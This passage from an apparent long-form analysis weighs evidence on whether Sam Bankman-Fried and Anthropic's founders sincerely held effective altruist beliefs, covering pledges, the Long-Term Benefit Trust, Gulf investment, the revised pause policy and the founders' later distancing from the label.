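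A few days after the bankruptcy, Bankman-Fried exchanged messages with Kelsey Piper, a Vox reporter who was close to EA. When she asked whether his talk about ethics had mostly been a front, he agreed a lot of it was, though not all. He described a "dumb game we woke westerners play", in which people say the right things so everyone will like them.

Many readers took the messages as a confession that he had never believed in EA. He said afterwards that he had thought he was writing to a friend. If so, the messages are more credible, since people are often franker in private. But he was bitter, disgraced and short of sleep, and he was describing ten years of his life in a few lines. Two weeks later he told an interviewer that he had been referring to the things companies do to look good, and that he had sincerely cared about causes such as malaria and pandemics. By then he needed sympathy,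 so the correction is weak evidence too.

His earlier statements are better evidence. In March 2022, when he was rich and admired, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him on a podcast about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried said he would play, with some caveats, and would be willing to keep playing. One round has an expected value of

$$0.51 \times 2 + 0.49 \times 0 = 1.02 \text{ worlds}$$

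which is slightly better than keeping the one we have. After ten rounds the expected value is about 1.22 worlds, but the chance that any world is left is

$$0.51^{10} \approx 0.1\%.$$

Most people, including many effective altruists, consider this a reason not to judge gambles by expected value alone. Bankman-Fried publicly accepted the gamble, which made him look irresponsible.

Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had been Sam Bankman-Fried's girlfriend, testified at his trial in October 2023 that he would accept a coin toss that might destroy the world if winning made it more than twice as good. She also said he had told her that he was a utilitarian and didn't think rules against lying and stealing fitted into that view. Ellison had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with prosecutors in the hope of a lighter sentence, so she had a reason to help them. But her account of the coin toss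 closely matches what he had told Cowen before anyone accused him of a crime.

The jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Neither the jury nor the judge had to decide whether he was a sincere altruist. Michael Lewis's biography *Going Infinite* (2023) portrays him as really organising his life around such calculations, although critics thought Lewis, who had spent months with him, was too sympathetic. The blog, the donations, the podcast and the testimony all support Lewis's portrayal. The penthouse in the Bahamas and the private jets do not fit it, but people with sincere beliefs often make exceptions for themselves.

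Even if Bankman-Fried was sincere about EA, that would not show that EA caused the fraud. Alameda had lost a great deal of money, and wanting to avoid ruin is enough to explain why he took more from customers. Believing that lying is acceptable when the stakes are high may have made this easier for him, or he may have used that belief as an excuse after deciding to take the money, and Ellison's testimony can't establish which.

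80,000 Hours had presented Bankman-Fried as a model of earning to give, which it now says it deeply regrets. The second edition of its career guide, from 2023, uses him as a cautionary tale. His story also shows a weakness in measuring success by counting changed plans. In 2014, an evaluator would have seen a talented student who heard an argument, changed course and gave away half his salary, and would have had good reason to record a success.

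## Pledges, investors and costly choices as evidence of belief

Sacrifices are better evidence of belief than statements, especially when a founder wants money from effective altruists and may profit from sounding like one. For example, Bankman-Fried's donations as a young trader were better evidence of what he believed than anything he told interviewers.

A promise is weaker evidence of belief than a completed gift, because a sincere promise looks the same as an insincere one until the money is given. A founder who sincerely promises to give away $16 billion expects to end up $16 billion poorer, while one who doesn't mean it expects to lose only some reputation, perhaps years from now.

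Even a completed gift doesn't show which belief motivated it. Andrew Carnegie, for example, gave away most of his fortune a century before effective altruism existed. To connect a gift with it, we also need to know when the giver decided on the gift, what reasons they gave and where the money went.

### The 80% pledge

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each promised to give away 80% of their shares in the company. Ben Mann is not one of the seven. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that the company's stock market filing doesn't count him as a "co-founder" or disclose his stake.

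Dario Amodei wrote about the pledge in a January 2026 essay, but some version of it is older. If Vendrov correctly remembers what his recruiter told him, the co-founders had already pledged two-thirds of their shares by around late 2022, when those shares were worth far less. Investors valued the whole company at $4.1 billion in the spring of 2023, according to Fore.

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026, after selling shares at $83 each. The seven founders hold about 1.69 billion shares between them, so at that price their pledge is worth, in billions of dollars,

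$$1.69 \times 0.8 \times 83 \approx 112.$$

The pledge has no legal force. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) quotes the filing's description of the founders' promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with the timing, amounts and recipients still undecided. The founders also agreed not to sell most of their shares for up to a year, so their slow start to giving is weak evidence of whether they are sincere.

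If the founders keep their promise, each will give away about $16 billion and keep about $4 billion. Giving away that much would hardly change how any of them lives. The $10,000 that Amodei gave away as a graduate student probably reduced his comfort more.

The founders would not have to give up control either. They vote together through a company of their own, and a founder stays a member by keeping 2% of the shares they held at the listing. A founder could give away 98% of those shares and still help decide how the group votes, as Sataua (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*.

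Amodei publicly justified the pledge by pointing to inequality. He wrote that wealth could become concentrated enough to "break society" and that rich people had an obligation to help. This argument is consistent with effective altruism, but also with older philanthropy such as Andrew Carnegie's. Amodei was also writing for a public that was becoming nervous about AI fortunes.

A story Jared Kaplan told in April 2025 points more directly to EA. He recalled that he and Amodei, as doctoral students, shared a car to a fellowship event and spent the ride discussing how to investigate which charitable causes "could do the most good". AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) retells it as the start of their friendship. Kaplan told the story years later, but it fits the giving that Amodei described in 2010. It is also the only sign that Kaplan was interested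 in such questions before he worked on AI.

Rich technologists often fail to give on this scale. The historian of philanthropy Benjamin Soskis thinks few have "actually managed to empty the safe", according to an Associated Press report republished by AsiaOne. According to Transformer, David Callahan, the founder of Inside Philanthropy, expects Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually because there is little else to do with so much money. If he is right, keeping their promise would be only moderate evidence of their belief.

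### Money that has already moved

Amodei has completed at least one large gift. He has put 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, according to Lichtenberg. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor permanently gives up the money, usually gets an immediate tax deduction, and then recommends which organisations should receive it. Amodei can still vote the shares, but he no longer owns them. They are worth about $380 million at $83 each and make up just under 2% of his shares, counting those he gave away.

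| Commitment | Approximate value | Who pays | Can the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' 80% pledge | $112 billion at $83 a share | Founders | Yes |
| Amodei's shares in donor-advised funds | $380 million at $83 | Amodei | No |
| Employees' pledged shares | $23 billion at $95 | Employees | Not once a fund owns them |
| Company match for employees | $53 billion at $95 | All shareholders | Depends on the employees' gifts |
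| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion at $83 | All shareholders | The company still owns the fund |

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation scheme. For each share they pledge, the company adds three if they have been there longer and one if they are newer. TechCrunch's estimates, which Canelakes reports, put the employees' pledges at $23 billion and the match at about $53 billion. If the company matches everything in full, and $x$ billion of the pledges came from longer-serving staff, then

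$$3x + (23 - x) = 53, \quad \text{so} \quad x = 15.$$

Longer-serving staff would then account for about two-thirds of the pledged stock. This is consistent with early employees being more committed to giving, but their shares are also worth far more, so the two-thirds figure may only reflect their greater wealth.

With the match, an employee who gives up $1,000 can send $4,000 to charity, so taking part shows less devotion than an unmatched gift of the same size. But a purely selfish employee would still keep the $1,000. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, put the employees' shares and options at close to $250 billion at the listing price. At that price, their pledges come to about $20 billion, or roughly 8% of the total.

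Charities have received little of the pledged money so far. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and donor-advised funds have no deadline for paying out. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which received 5% of the company's shares, has no timetable for paying out either. The founders own about a tenth of Anthropic, so other shareholders bore most of the cost of setting up the fund.

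The gifts paid out by December 2026 do not look much like EA. In November Anthropic promised $50 million to Bay Area nonprofits, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, two organisations that help homeless people and a firefighters' toy programme. The US Treasury secretary also said that at least one co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings scheme for American children. By GiveWell's estimates, malaria nets would do more good than any of these, but companies and their owners often give to gain goodwill locally and in Washington. The shares in donor-advised funds are worth hundreds of times as much as that first $500,000, and who eventually receives that money will be better evidence of what the donors believe.

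### The investors who came first

Anthropic had no product when it started, and its first large investors were people who already worried about AI. Jaan Tallinn led its first funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. In April 2022 Bankman-Fried led a round of $580 million. FTX and its related businesses reportedly paid $500 million for 13.56% of the company, which implies a total value, in millions of dollars, of

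$$\frac{500}{0.1356} \approx 3{,}700.$$

Bankman-Fried's businesses supplied about 70% of the money from the two rounds, and at least some of it later turned out to be FTX customers' deposits.

A founder in 2021 therefore had a strong financial reason to sound like an effective altruist, because these investors, unlike those who cared only about profit, wanted to hear about existential risk. This is a good reason to discount what Anthropic's founders told such investors about their motives.

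The incentive can't explain where Dario Amodei's views came from, because he had written about them eleven years before Tallinn's investment. It could matter more for Tom Brown, Chris Olah or Sam McCandlish, who left no such record. But they said hardly anything about EA in public during those years, when talking about it would have been most profitable. They may have said more in private meetings with investors.

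A spokesperson said that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit personally, according to AsiaOne. The shares they gave up later rose enormously in value. Their decision is good evidence that they meant what they said about giving, but it is not evidence about the founders they had backed.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

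Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors may weigh a public mission against profit. Its founders thought this was too weak because, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains, the legal form makes directors answerable only to shareholders. So in 2023 they created a trust whose members own no shares in the company. The trust has a special class of stock that lets its trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

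All five original trustees had some connection to EA.

| Trustee | Time on the Trust | Connection to EA |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | 2023 | Founded the Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy funded |
| Paul Christiano | 2023–2024 | Advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Amodei |
| Kanika Bahl | 2023–2026 | Ran a charity whose deworming programme GiveWell had recommended |
| Zach Robinson | 2023–2026 | Ran Effective Ventures in the US, later the Centre for Effective Altruism |
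| Neil Buddy Shah | Since 2023, now chair | Former managing director of GiveWell |
| Richard Fontaine | Since 2025 | Runs a security think tank that has taken Open Philanthropy grants |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January to August 2026 | No personal tie known |
| Ben Bernanke | Since July 2026 | No personal tie known |
| Chris Stubbs | Since October 2026 | No personal tie known |

By December 2026 Shah was the only trustee with a close tie to effective altruism. Bernanke once ran the US central bank, and Stubbs is a Harvard astrophysicist. Cuéllar, a former judge, left the Trust to work for Anthropic (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Trustees choose their successors, so people from effective altruism helped pick replacements from outside the movement.

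The Trust has real power on paper. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its listing, the trustees can elect and remove a majority of the board. According to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), that majority is four of seven directors, and the Trust can also stop some company decisions. In early October 2026 three of those four seats were filled, by Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, none of whom is known for work on AI safety.

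A single special share also gives the founders as a group 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. An earlier post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule or change the Trust and that Anthropic hadn't published the details. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found that the trust agreement was still secret that October.

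Anthropic's founders gave up some control by creating the Trust. Founders who cared only about money and control would have had little reason to hand board seats to outsiders. The choice of first trustees also shows whom Anthropic's founders trusted in 2023. But the founders could recover control with enough votes, and a safety-minded structure also appealed to the investors and researchers they wanted. The Trust would be much stronger evidence of their beliefs if it had ever forced the company to do something expensive, but there is no public record of this.

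### Founding a rival

Anthropic's founders left well-paid jobs at the leading laboratory for a company with no revenue. They gave safety and trust as their reasons. Several former employees gave Nolan the same reasons, though some added that Amodei's personal conflicts with Altman had played a part.

Critics, including some effective altruists, call this a rationalisation. Amodei had pushed OpenAI to train GPT-3 on every chip in a new supercomputer, and he and three other future founders of Anthropic had published research showing that models improve reliably as they get bigger. The critics argue that people who feared a race should not have given others such a good reason to race and then joined in themselves.

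The founders' decision to leave good jobs and start a company in 2020 fits sincere belief and rationalisation about equally well. They could not have counted on their $20 billion stakes at the time, since most start-ups of this kind would have been expected to fail. But ambitious people often leave good jobs to start companies for reasons unrelated to EA.

The equal division of shares among Anthropic's seven founders is slightly better evidence. Each holds about 1.4% of the company, including Amodei, the chief executive, who could probably have demanded more. This counts against simple greed as his motive, though he may have accepted an equal share just to keep the group together.

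### Holding back Claude

Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022 but did not release it. The company wrote in March 2023 that it had chosen to use the model for safety research first because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and quickly gained a very large audience. Anthropic released Claude the following March, and Claude has never been as popular as ChatGPT among ordinary users.

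Belief and profit favoured different choices here. A start-up that only wanted to win would probably have released its chatbot first, so the decision not to is better evidence than the company's founding that the concern was sincere rather than a rationalisation.

Anthropic's decision not to release a chatbot in the summer of 2022 still isn't a clean test of its leaders' beliefs. Almost nobody then foresaw how popular chatbots would become, including many people at OpenAI, so Anthropic's leaders thought they were giving up much less than they were. They also had other reasons to wait, with only a few dozen staff and no experience of running a consumer product, and $500 million from FTX meant they could afford to. The company explained its decision after ChatGPT had succeeded, when it was more flattering to seem restrained than slow. An internal memo from 2022 in which the leaders weighed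 the commercial loss against the risk of a race would settle much of this.

Critics add that the restraint did not last. Moskovitz later said he had understood that Anthropic's releases would not meaningfully advance the frontier, and the writer Gwern Branwen got a similar impression from a 2022 conversation with Amodei. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which beat OpenAI's best public model on many tests. Anthropic had never published a promise not to advance the frontier, so people may have inferred one because they hoped for it. But if Amodei did give that impression, he gave it to the kind of people whose support the company needed.

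### Money from the Gulf

In 2017 Amodei considered quitting OpenAI over a proposal to sell advanced AI to Russia and China, among others. In 2024, when FTX's bankruptcy managers were selling its Anthropic shares, Anthropic reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. Then in July 2025 Wired published a memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined a funding round that September, and the Emirati fund MGX joined another in February 2026.

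Amodei told staff that the money would probably enrich dictators, but that it was hard to run a business on the principle that "no bad person should ever benefit from our success". He would have preferred a rule that no AI company could take such money. But he argued that Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier if it alone refused, and that it could limit the damage by not giving the investors control.

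Amodei wrote this to employees who might object, which makes it more credible than a press release. But his reasoning is also very convenient, because if staying at the frontier is necessary for safety, almost anything that keeps Anthropic there can count as safety work. Critics see this as a clear case of motivated reasoning. A sincere person who judges acts by their consequences could reach the same conclusion, so we can't tell from the decision whether Amodei is such a person. A refusal would have been much stronger evidence, because it would have cost the company billions.

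### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sets out safety measures for increasingly capable models. The original version committed the company to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* records the company's hope that other laboratories would adopt the same standard and that competition would then push them all to solve safety problems. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within nine months.

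On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The new version of its policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's main defence of the change is that if one careful company stops while its rivals carry on, the least careful developers will set the pace. The company also promised regular public reports on risk and more outside review.

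Holden Karnofsky led the revision. According to Transformer, he defended approaches that get companies to do more and more to reduce risk in ways that "don't slow them down". Critics saw this as motivated reasoning. The timing gave them some support, since Anthropic had finalised a funding round at a $380 billion valuation earlier that month and a pause would have been very expensive. Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, also held a stake worth about $20 billion by the time of the listing.

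However, Karnofsky already had that family interest, through his marriage to one of Anthropic's founders, when he wrote a paper for the Carnegie Endowment in September 2024, before he worked at Anthropic. The paper favoured "if-then commitments", under which a company would delay a model if it couldn't put the right safeguards in place. The family's shares therefore can't by themselves explain why he later changed his emphasis. He may have absorbed his colleagues' views, as Carlsmith feared he himself might. He may also have noticed that governments had not made rivals accept the same limits.

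The revision is better evidence about how reliable such promises are than about Karnofsky's sincerity. In 2023 the promise to pause placed almost no burden on Anthropic, since its models were nowhere near dangerous enough to trigger it. It could have become a burden by 2026, and the company withdrew it. Keeping it then would have been excellent evidence of belief. Withdrawing it is a reason to give less weight to the founders' other revocable promise, about their shares, though it does not prove a lack of belief, because the argument about rivals might be correct.

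The same reasoning applies to the listing documents. As Mowshowitz reads them, Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does, and it tells investors it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. He thinks the company plays down both the danger and how much it would give up for safety. Investors are the audience most likely to dislike a promise to sacrifice profit, so the filing may understate what the founders would do. Even so, Anthropic included a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which few companies would put in a prospectus.

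The new policy requires outside reviewers of Anthropic's claims to have no financial interest in the company. But Karnofsky noted that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the safety nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing. Even a sincere donation could make such a group reluctant to criticise Anthropic. METR, which tests AI models for danger, told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies and their executives.

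### Former allies

People who worked on AI safety supported Anthropic for most of its history, but some had turned against it by the time of the listing. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco office and demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI.

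Anthropic replied that it remained true to its vision and had set out to show that a company could build AI carefully, succeed commercially and make its rivals compete on safety. But because that aim includes commercial success, Anthropic can cite its success as support for this reply whether or not its founders are sincere.

One of the protesters was Jacob Coxon, who had resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in September because he thought the company was behaving recklessly. By leaving two months before the listing, he presumably gave up a valuable job and any shares he had not yet earned. That is a sacrifice, so by the standard applied to the founders we should believe he means what he says. His sacrifice doesn't make him right about Anthropic, and some of the colleagues who stayed may be just as worried about AI but think they can do more about it from inside.

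## Public distancing from effective altruism after 2022

Calling themselves effective altruists could help or hurt founders, depending on the year. In 2021 and most of 2022, the label could help a company like Anthropic attract investors and staff. In November 2022, FTX collapsed, and Bankman-Fried became the most famous effective altruist in the world. A year later, much of Silicon Valley blamed the movement for Altman's dismissal from OpenAI. By September 2026, the US Department of War was attacking EA by name.

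These changes offer a rough test of whether leaders' support for EA was sincere. Anthropic's founders didn't cause FTX's collapse in November 2022, and it couldn't change their reasons for what they had already done, but it did change how useful the EA label was. Leaders who had used EA language for advantage would likely have used it freely before the collapse and dropped it afterwards, while sincere believers would likely have kept it.

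### Why a believer might drop the name

The prediction about sincere believers is unreliable because FTX's collapse changed people's opinions as well as their incentives. Someone who had admired effective altruism could honestly think worse of it after seeing what Bankman-Fried had done.

Effective altruists also have their own reason to drop the name, because they judge acts largely by results. If the label makes officials less willing to listen to warnings about AI, then by their own standard they should stop using it. By 2025 many people who had once called themselves effective altruists, most of whom had no company to protect, described themselves only as working on AI safety, and some local EA groups had taken neutral names.

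A recruiter for EA organisations wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025 that some candidates had turned down leadership jobs because they didn't want people there criticising their personal lives.

Some invented numbers show how much this weakens the test. Suppose that, once the label becomes expensive, an opportunist drops it with a probability of 0.9 and a sincere believer with a probability of 0.6. If we thought a leader equally likely to be either, then after they drop it the probability that they are an opportunist is

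$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.6} = 60\%,$$

which is hardly more than the 50% we started with. For a leader who keeps the label, the probability of sincerity is

$$\frac{0.4}{0.4+0.1} = 80\%.$$

Keeping a label that has become a liability is therefore much better evidence than dropping it. Ben Mann's case offers fairly good evidence of this kind, because he recommended 80,000 Hours to podcast listeners in July 2025, when the label was already a liability.

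### What the Amodeis said, and when

| Date | Speaker | Statement | Value of the label at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2010 | Dario Amodei | Explained his donation on GiveWell's blog | The label didn't exist |
| October 2017 | Daniela Amodei, with Karnofsky | "Excited about effective altruism", on their wedding website | Some, though the readers were guests |
| March 2022 | Both siblings | Talked about their early giving on a podcast | High |
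| July 2023 | Dario Amodei | Not an effective altruist, but sympathetic | Negative, after FTX |
| March 2025 | Daniela Amodei | "I don't identify with that terminology" | Negative, after FTX and the OpenAI crisis |
| By September 2026 | Dario Amodei | Insisted in interviews that he is not a member | Very negative, in Washington |

The later statements look like what an opportunist would say, but an opportunist should also have made more of the EA label in 2022. The Future of Life Institute, whose founders include Anthropic's investor Tallinn, produced a podcast with the Amodei siblings that March, a month before Bankman-Fried's investment. When the host linked their early giving to the EA community, Dario Amodei corrected the history. Someone exploiting the label would probably have accepted the compliment, though Amodei may have been warmer about EA in private.

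In *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) reports that Amodei told a New York Times podcast in July 2023 that he didn't consider himself an effective altruist but was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". He said this eight months after FTX's collapse and four months before the OpenAI crisis, so only the collapse can have influenced his statement. He may have held this halfway position for a long time. It matches how Karnofsky described his housemates, possibly including the Amodeis, in 2016, before the label could hurt anyone's reputation.

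Daniela Amodei's public position changed more clearly. Her 2017 wedding website predates Anthropic, so she can't have written it to please the company's investors. Her early enthusiasm for effective altruism was probably sincere, and we don't know whether it faded or she stopped expressing it publicly.

### An "outdated term"

Daniela Amodei told Wired in March 2025 that she was "not the expert on effective altruism", that she didn't identify with the terminology, and that it seemed to her "a bit of an outdated term". Askell told the same magazine that she had met effective altruists at Anthropic, but EA was "not a theme of the organization or anything".

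Others can't verify whether Daniela Amodei identifies with effective altruism. Her claim not to be an expert on it is harder to accept, because she is married to a co-founder of GiveWell, though she may have been comparing herself with him. She was partly right that the term was outdated. Many people in her part of the movement were giving it up, but the Centre for Effective Altruism and thousands of people still used it. The term was current again eighteen months later, when The Economist ran a cover story about effective altruism.

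Whether Askell's remark to Wired was accurate depends on what she meant by a theme. Most employees probably weren't effective altruists, and a new engineer might have worked there for months without discussing effective altruism. But all three trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust at the time had ties to EA. A reader who knew only Askell's remark would have been surprised to learn of these ties, and that one trustee ran the Centre for Effective Altruism.

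### The argument about candour

Some effective altruists were more annoyed than surprised. Within days, a contributor to the EA Forum posted a list of Anthropic's ties to the movement, including the siblings' early interest in GiveWell, the pledges, the shared house, the trustees and the investors. The list also included Anthropic's hiring of someone to work on the welfare of AI models, a subject few people outside EA discuss. The post's title played on the phrase "not consistently candid," which OpenAI's board had used when it dismissed Altman.

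The contributor objected to the siblings' implying that there was little connection, not to their refusing the label, and thought they could simply have said that EA ideas motivated many people at Anthropic. The contributor asked why people should trust the company's leaders about more important things if they were evasive about facts that anyone could look up.

One reply was that people think more clearly if they keep their identity small, an idea from an essay by the investor Paul Graham. A person who calls herself an effective altruist may start defending the movement out of loyalty, so she can reasonably hold its ideas without using the label. This is a good reason to decline the label, but it doesn't explain why someone would play down what she knows about the subject. Critics replied that Graham had never recommended hiding one's background.

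An Anthropic employee who does identify as an effective altruist defended the remarks by arguing that journalists can pick the most damaging sentence from a long interview and print it alone, which would make almost anybody look bad. The employee still thought the quotations were fairly misleading when read in isolation, and wouldn't have said those things. Another defender noted that the whole dispute concerned 44 words and that Wired's article mentioned the EA investors. Both points count against treating the remarks as a plan to deceive. The Forum post cited only one article, which is weak evidence for an accusation about how a company habitually behaves.

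Other people thought the speakers might have changed their minds. The pledges were more than ten years old, and EA in 2010 was a small group interested in giving to charity. It had since become much larger and more concerned with AI, and had gone through a huge fraud. One early signer of the pledge had reportedly left because he thought the movement had become too stupid. People could leave because the movement had changed, even if their own views had not. The critics fairly replied that an honest person who has left a movement can say that they used to belong and explain what changed. Daniela Amodei did neither in the quotes Wired printed.

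One commenter found the outrage puzzling because executives of companies worth $61.5 billion, Anthropic's value at the time, almost always talk like this. If so, the remarks are almost no evidence of either opportunism or sincerity. For example, if an opportunist would make them with probability 0.98 and a sincere person with probability 0.95, they would raise the chance of opportunism from 50% to about 51%.

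I think both sides were partly right, since the remarks were evasive, but evasiveness on this subject is weak evidence about whether someone is sincere.

### A political insult

Few people outside technology had heard of EA in early 2025, and one participant in the Forum dispute argued that hardly anyone except effective altruists cared about it. That soon changed. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it frightened people to get rules that suited it. Dario Amodei responded by listing policies on which the company and the administration agreed. Sacks has also described organisations linked to EA as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*).

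In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of using the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism to "strong arm the United States military into submission" (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Many people who know nothing about effective altruism also object to mass surveillance, so Hegseth was applying the label to a dispute that had little to do with the philosophy.

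The attacks multiplied in September 2026, after Amodei and other AI leaders called for slower development. President Trump told Nvidia's chief executive that "the whole thing is a hoax". The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and its under secretary Emil Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

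A Trump political adviser from outside the White House then wrote a memo that circulated inside it. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy for *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. The adviser named both Amodeis among the people who "built the network", called their ties "the Anthropic knot", and accused EA of putting "shrimp over families" and hypothetical future people over the living. The memo exaggerates Dario Amodei's role. He did recruit donors before the movement had a name, but other people founded its organisations.

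Altman, Hassabis and Musk had also called for slowing AI development, and none of them is an effective altruist. Forlini suggests that opponents of regulation attacked EA to discredit much wider concern about AI before Congress could act on it. EA is a convenient target because about 70% of its members lean left, 75% are white and their average age is 32. The attacks may not have worked, since a Politico poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, but a single poll can't show what effect they had.

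Because of the insult, Amodei may be rejecting the movement as the memo describes it when he tells an interviewer in 2026 that he is not an effective altruist. A person who rejects that movement can still compare charities by the lives they save.

Amodei also publicly emphasised the benefits of AI, and on 27 September he had dinner with Trump. *Let's go and let's win* (Constantin, 2026) takes its title from Trump's remarks about AI a few hours before the dinner. Months earlier, White House officials had advised against a meeting because "Dario's a little too weird". The invitation suggests that the administration's hostility to the effective altruism label was at least partly tactical.

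### Keeping METR

Anthropic's leaders avoided the name "effective altruism" but kept working with people from the movement. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's, and he named METR. METR grew out of a research centre founded by his former housemate Paul Christiano. The New York Post attacked the choice at once. *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s handpicked super-woke globalists* (Barrabi, 2026) traced METR's roots to leading effective altruists and mentioned Bankman-Fried's investment in Anthropic.

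Anthropic gave METR's team access a month later, whereas a leader who cared only about escaping the EA label would have found another evaluator. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wrote that evaluators need expertise and independence, including owning no shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic was also working with the consultancy Accenture, which is not an EA organisation. Few groups have METR's experience, so Anthropic may have had little choice, but the decision still did it some political harm.

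Some critics of METR's independence did not want less regulation. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examined the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that had published conditions for evaluation work. The same people sat on different boards, and many of the organisations had grown with EA money. One METR board member, for instance, had been a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. The head of a third group, Guidelight, had worked at OpenAI, at the Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy funded and at an EA-linked philanthropic adviser.

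This is a better argument than the Post's, because it concerns who pays and employs whom. An evaluator who owns no shares in Anthropic can still depend on donors and friends who do. But shared origins don't guarantee leniency. Steven Adler, who co-founded Guidelight, is one of Anthropic's harsher critics.

### The label at the listing

The press returned to the subject when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Several of Anthropic's founders had no dated tie to EA, so Tangermann's (2026) description of the company as "born out of the effective altruist movement", in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, is too simple. Stock (2026) was more careful in *Effective Altruism's big payday*, writing that being an effective altruist is not compulsory at Anthropic "but it probably helps", and that Amodei "denies current affiliation".

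Shultz compared the wedding website and the 2010 blog post with the siblings' later remarks and concluded that the siblings were "full of it". The comparison is fair to Daniela Amodei's words in Wired, but less fair to her brother, who had admitted his sympathy for effective altruism in 2023. Shultz also sorted Anthropic's newly rich employees into effective altruists, people "hiding in plain sight" and the merely curious. Under these categories, a denial can't count in anyone's favour, because someone who was hiding would also deny it.

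Shultz cites a New York Times investigation from 5 November, which reported that other Anthropic co-founders had shown a strong interest in EA when they lived together in a San Francisco house. If the report is right, one or more of the founders who have said little about EA in public may have been interested in it before Anthropic existed. It would help to know which founders showed this interest, and in which year.

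Nolan reported that on the day of the listing, Daniela Amodei joked that people had called Anthropic weird. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes her brother as saying that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been in the company's DNA from the start. Anthropic's website still promised decisions that "maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run", which is close to a definition of longtermism. The company had given up the movement's name but kept much of its vocabulary. Mills would have expected this of people who now had to explain themselves to shareholders, but a believer would do the same if only the name had become a problem.

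These statements are weak evidence of what motivated the earlier decisions, because people can leave a movement that once changed their lives or stay loyal to one that never affected their careers. Daniela Amodei's remarks show that by March 2025 she no longer wanted the label in public, but not why she joined OpenAI in 2018. Similarly, her brother's denial in 2023 doesn't show why he began judging safety proposals for Open Philanthropy in 2015.

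## What scholars and critics have concluded about the tie

Most of the scholars and journalists who have written about EA and the AI industry are critical of both. They agree that EA ideas are common among people who work on AI safety, but disagree about where the ideas came from and whether people act on them. Few try to explain why a particular founder made a particular decision, so their evidence is often more about the movement than about Amodei or Altman.

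### How beliefs spread among safety researchers

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes the people who work on AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. It examines the community's career advice, web forums, forecasts of AI progress, research and prize competitions, and argues that these reinforce one another. For example, a forecast that powerful AI is close can make a safety career look urgent. A new researcher might then write an essay for a competition and post it on a forum, where the next student reads it.

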